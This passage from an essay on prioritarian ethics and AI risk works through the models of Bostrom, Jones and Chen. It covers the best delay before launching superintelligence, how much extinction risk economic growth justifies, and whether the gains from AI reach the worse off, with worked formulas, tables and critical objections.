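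Their disagreement still affects whether either safeguard is worth its cost. It also affects which options the caps exclude. On the lower estimate, B's risk without protection would be 0.6%, so a 2% limit would no longer exclude option 1.

Uncertainty about a whole group's risk is different from variation within the group. If everyone in B faces the same risk, and it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, each person's risk is 3% on the available evidence. A 4% cap allows this if the regulator applies it to the best estimate, 3%, and forbids it if the regulator applies it to the highest plausible estimate, 5%. The regulator has to choose which estimate to use in advance, or the cap will do little to constrain its decision.

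HM Treasury advises analysts to give a central estimate with a range, and to examine several scenarios when the future is very uncertain. It warns that ordinary confidence intervals often miss rare and extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic. For AI, a range that leaves out the worst outcomes may leave out most of the expected deaths.

### From exposure profile to reported ranking

An analyst could put these checks together as follows:

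1. Fill in the exposure profile with a range for each risk. Split any group whose members differ greatly in risk or well-being, as far as the evidence allows.
2. Record how much each option lowers each group's risk, which estimates depend on the same unknown, and whether the deaths would happen together.
3. Apply any limit on individual risk to each subgroup separately.
4. Calculate the expected deaths and total expected well-being without weights.
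5. Calculate the break-even γ under the ex ante and ex post rules, and repeat the calculation with other plausible figures for death and for the reductions in risk.
6. Ask the decision-makers which side of the break-even point they are on, preferably before they know which option their answer will favour.
7. Report the ranking together with the assumptions that would reverse it.

For the fictional example, the result might read: "Both options prevent one million expected deaths. Option 1 preserves twice as much well-being and ranks first if γ is below about 1. Option 2 ranks first if γ is higher. It also ranks first if γ is above about 0.4 and B's victims are young enough that death leaves them at 10. If half of B faces a 5% risk, a 4% limit on risk rules out option 1."

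## Whether priority for the worse off favours earlier AI

Delaying advanced AI also shifts risk between people, so an analyst could evaluate a delay using the same steps as for a safeguard. The exposure profile would have to include the deaths that AI might prevent. Someone who dies of cancer during a ten-year pause loses as much as someone of the same age killed by an engineered pathogen. The people most likely to die during a pause are old, sick or poor, and if they are also the worse off, priority for the worse off could be a reason to develop AI sooner.

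### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI far more capable than people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only people alive now and considers only how long and how well they live.

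In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

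(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made every year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Waiting can make the launch safer. Let the risk of failure start at p₀ and fall at a constant rate r, and let each person's yearly risk of death be m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Life expectancy is then highest with a delay of

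(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or with no delay if the result is negative. For the average person, m₀ is 1/40. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, and the remaining risk at launch is 19%. Much faster progress would shorten the delay because the risk would soon be low. Much slower progress would usually shorten it too, because waiting would achieve so little.

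Bostrom expects large safety gains in the first weeks or months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects smaller gains later. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The pause should be shorter if the system keeps passing tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

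### Who would want an early launch

The best date differs between people. The table applies the same formulas to people with 10, 40 and 60 years left to live. The last column assumes 1,400 years of life after success and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Best delay |
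|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 99% | 4 months |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 9 years |
| 60 | 25% | 96% | 13 years |

Suppose success would add 20 years and the risk of failure is 40%. A launch raises the life expectancy of someone with 10 years left to 0.6 × 30 = 18 years. For someone with 60 years left, it lowers life expectancy to 0.6 × 80 = 48 years.

People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is shorter when the old, the sick and the poor get extra weight than under a utilitarian sum over the same people. The old and the sick have another reason to favour an earlier launch, because they may die before the odds improve.

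According to Bostrom, poor people have less time left to live on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the difference in age structure only partly offsets this gap. But individuals vary widely. A healthy teenager in Nigeria can expect far more years than a pensioner in Japan, and has more reason to wait.

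Bostrom also worries that if the people who influence a launch are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is less confident of this if a single developer or international body controls the timing.

### Four ways to count age

Whether older people are worse off depends on the measure used. Bostrom considers four measures and how each would change the best delay for a prioritarian.

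| What makes a person better off | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|
| Having more years left | Shorter |
| Having already lived more years | Pulls towards longer |
| Having a longer life in total | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little value in living longer | Much longer |

He rejects the measure based on years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because of having lived fewer years so far. The measure based on total length of life gives them equal claims.

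That measure is the closest to lifetime well-being, although it ignores the quality of the years. In rich countries, it favours an earlier launch if medicine keeps improving at its recent pace. People of about 80 would then have the shortest expected total lives, because centenarians have already lived longer and children can expect decades of medical progress. In poor countries, high infant mortality gives newborns a short expected life too, so the effect is harder to predict.

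The last measure is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life. In a strict version, where years after 70 are worth nothing, a 30-year-old who would otherwise reach 70 gains nothing from living for centuries and shouldn't accept any risk for it. If AI also doubled the quality of the years before 70, the highest risk the 30-year-old should accept would be 50%. A 75-year-old would have nothing at stake, so the decision would depend on the interests of the young.

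Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem to have little value because they so often bring pain, illness and loneliness, all of which successful AI is supposed to remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence against dismissing the value of old people's lives, but it provides little evidence about the value of a thousandth year. Someone can reject a limit at 70 and still think that a person's first 70 years matter more than the 70 years after their thousandth birthday.

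### Priority between people and priority between outcomes

All four measures compare people's lives as they would go without AI. An ex post prioritarian also considers how badly off people would be if the launch killed them. Bostrom doesn't calculate this effect, but it follows from his assumptions and the additive ex post rule. With lifetime well-being measured simply in years lived, a 30-year-old who would otherwise reach 70 should accept a risk of up to x, where

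(1 − x) × g(1,430) + x × g(30) = g(70)

At γ = 1, x is (ln 1,430 − ln 70) / (ln 1,430 − ln 30), or about 78%.

| γ | Age 30, would otherwise reach 70 | Age 75, would otherwise reach 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 78% | 96% |
| 2 | 42% | 88% |

The limit falls as γ rises, because dying at 30 leaves someone very badly off, while the extra centuries would go to someone who was already doing extremely well. It falls less for the 75-year-old, who has had a long life even if the launch fails. Under the ex ante rule, each person's limit would stay at 97% or 99% for any γ, because the weights don't affect a choice that concerns only one person.

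These figures also depend on counting the years people have already lived. If only future years counted, death today would leave everyone with zero years, and no risk would be acceptable at a γ of 1 or more.

In a population, the two kinds of priority can favour opposite choices. Take two 30-year-olds, one with an illness that will kill her at 40 and one who will live to 80. A successful launch adds 20 years to each life, and a failed one kills both immediately. The launch raises the sick woman's life expectancy if the risk of failure is below 67%, but raises the healthy person's only if it is below 29%. The table shows the highest risk each rule allows.

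| Rule | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Equal-welfare | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| Additive ex post prioritarian | 40% | 33% | 27% |

The ex ante rule gives priority mainly to the sick woman, who still benefits from the launch at a higher risk, so the limit rises as Bostrom expects. The additive rule also gives her gain more weight, but the extra weight it gives to two deaths at 30 has a larger effect, so the limit falls.

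The equal-welfare rule gives results close to those of the ex ante rule because a failed launch leaves both women at the same level. If the launch instead killed a predictable share of a large population made up of such pairs, the dead and the survivors would be very unequal. The equal-welfare rule would then allow the same maximum share of deaths as the additive rule, 33% at γ = 1 and 27% at γ = 2. So whether priority favours an earlier launch depends on the form of the rule and, for the equal-welfare rule, on whether a failure would kill everyone.

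One of Bostrom's results supports the more cautious conclusion. When he assumes that people value each further year of life less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics research, the best delays become somewhat longer. He treats this curvature as a fact about what people want for themselves, separate from any moral priority, but mathematically it works much like the additive rule with a low γ.

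### Accepting a risk of extinction for growth

AI could also make people richer, which matters most to those who have little. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles I. Jones asks how much risk of extinction this gain would justify. He later estimated how much to spend on reducing that risk.

In his simple model, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

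yearly risk × v ≤ 10%

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Like the value of a statistical life, it rises as people get richer.

With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If well-being depends on the logarithm of consumption, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high. The total risk of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop when v reaches 5. Americans are already past that point, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

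With a more curved function, society should stop much sooner. Jones also calls his curvature γ, but it describes how much each person benefits from consumption, not priority between people. The logarithm has a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With a curvature of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

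Jones also considers a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction for three possible benefits.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
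| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, the value of a year of life has an upper limit, so even unlimited consumption justifies only a small gamble. Halving the death rate justifies a much bigger gamble, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and each additional year is assumed to be worth as much as the others. An additive prioritarian would dispute that assumption, since the second hundred years go to people who have already had the first.

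The same reasoning suggests that poorer people would accept more risk. In the simple model with logarithmic well-being, the average American should refuse to use the AI at a yearly risk of 2%. But for someone who consumes $10,000 a year, v is only about 4.6, and the AI would be worth using for almost four years, at a total risk of 7%. This is only a rough illustration, because Jones fitted the function to American incomes.

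In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that large improvements in living standards could make poorer countries more tolerant of the risk. A utilitarian can accept that claim, and ex ante priority would strengthen it. But it depends on incomes in poor countries growing as fast as the model predicts. Poor countries also could not take the risk alone, because extinction would kill everyone.

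Jones also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that, even if investors have ordinary attitudes to risk, markets may invest too much in AI capacity when each investor ignores the effect on everyone else's risk.

### Objections to the case for speed

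In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless, mainly because it leaves out future generations. He says that the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone challenges it, and that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. Studying one part of a moral question at a time is reasonable. But the paper also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, and readers may remember that phrase longer than the warnings.

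The restriction has a large effect on the result, even if people alive today care only a little about those who come later. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, launching after nine years gives the average person a life expectancy of about 910 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait about ten years longer, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

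Häggström's second objection is that the models measure people's well-being and mostly leave out their preferences. He expects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, but many people would plausibly refuse. Overriding them for their own good would be paternalistic, and he adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

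Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated preferences might differ from their own interests as he calculates them. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, misunderstand what is at stake, or give the answer that sounds respectable. They may also care about grandchildren or future generations. Only some of these reasons involve error, since a grandmother can understand the stakes and still prefer to wait until AI is safer for her grandchild.

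He answers that concern within families runs in both directions, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. Priority for the old would then slightly lengthen the best delay, since giving more weight to their wishes also gives more weight to the younger people they love. But as Häggström points out, this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

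Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of failure could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His simplest formula would then give the certain death of 97% of people the same value as a 97% chance that everyone dies, provided that survivors get 1,400 years, although most people would regard the certain death of 97% as an atrocity.

The equal-welfare rule does distinguish the two cases, because only the certain deaths create inequality between the living and the dead. If everyone is 30 and would otherwise reach 70, then at γ = 1 the gamble is worth 72 years and the certain deaths are worth 34. But the rule then puts the gamble just above living to 70, a ranking few people would accept, and the gamble would probably leave nobody alive to have children.

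Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, or even the prospect of one, would favour a longer wait. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait at current death rates. He tests the effect of lower death rates but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Priority for the worse off also complicates the case for waiting, because people who would die shortly before the breakthrough would be among the unluckiest, and a prioritarian would give extra weight to their interest in an earlier launch.

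In the models, immediate death is also the worst result of a failed launch. But people might instead survive in misery under whoever or whatever controlled the AI, and ex post priority would give that outcome great weight. However, Bostrom mentions that losing control of a superintelligent system might not kill everyone. The acceptable risk of losing control could then be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction.

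### Whether the benefits reach the worse off

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives a successful launch gets the new medicine. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others but considers the question outside the paper's scope. This leaves a serious gap in an argument that relies partly on priority for the poor.

Suppose a 30-year-old in a poor country would otherwise live to 70 and has only a small chance of getting the treatment after a successful launch. If she doesn't get it, her life goes on as before. The highest risk worth taking on her behalf is then as follows.

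| Chance of treatment | Ex ante | Additive ex post, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 25% | 3% |
| 10% | 77% | 26% |
| 100% | 97% | 78% |

Even a 1% chance of a very long life has a high expected value, so the ex ante limit is 25%. The additive rule gives such a small chance much less weight.

If a delay gave governments time to agree on wider access, poor people might gain by waiting even if the risk of failure stayed the same. At a 20% risk of failure, an immediate launch with a 1% chance of treatment would give someone with 40 years left a life expectancy of about 43 years. If waiting five years raised the chance of treatment to 10%, their life expectancy would be about 129 years, allowing for the possibility of dying during the wait.

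Sharing the gains could also change who supports AI. Andrew Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a household that lives mainly on wages and can't buy shares in the private companies that would profit most from a sudden advance. In one scenario, the advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

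A more favourable advance, which raises the household's share, is more than twice as likely in the main example. But a sufficiently cautious household would still permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI development. It wouldn't if it could buy shares in the private companies and benefit from their gains whatever happened. Some opposition to AI may therefore be a sensible response to a loss that people can't insure against.

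This result needs care because Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper's main text. He warns in his preface that the proposition about blocking AI is wrong as written and holds only without a risk of extinction, but the numerical example includes one. If we leave out extinction and the cost of blocking, the same figures imply that a household would prefer to avoid the advance only if the curvature of its utility were above about 5. Such a household would be much more cautious than one with the values of 1 to 3 in Jones's tables.

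The calculation about transfers doesn't depend on that proposition. Chen considers taxing the owners of AI companies and giving the household the proceeds, less some waste. In his most extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax would raise its consumption to three and a half times the original level, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. In the smaller advance, with the same rate of waste for each point of tax, a tax of about 23% would be enough to prevent any loss.

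Transfers on this scale could let people who stand to lose from AI gain from it instead, giving them a reason to want it sooner, but they would not help anyone the AI kills. The household must also be confident that the government will pay. After the tenfold advance, the owners of AI would receive more than 96% of all consumption before tax and might be powerful enough to refuse the tax. No government currently has the authority to collect it on behalf of workers in other countries.
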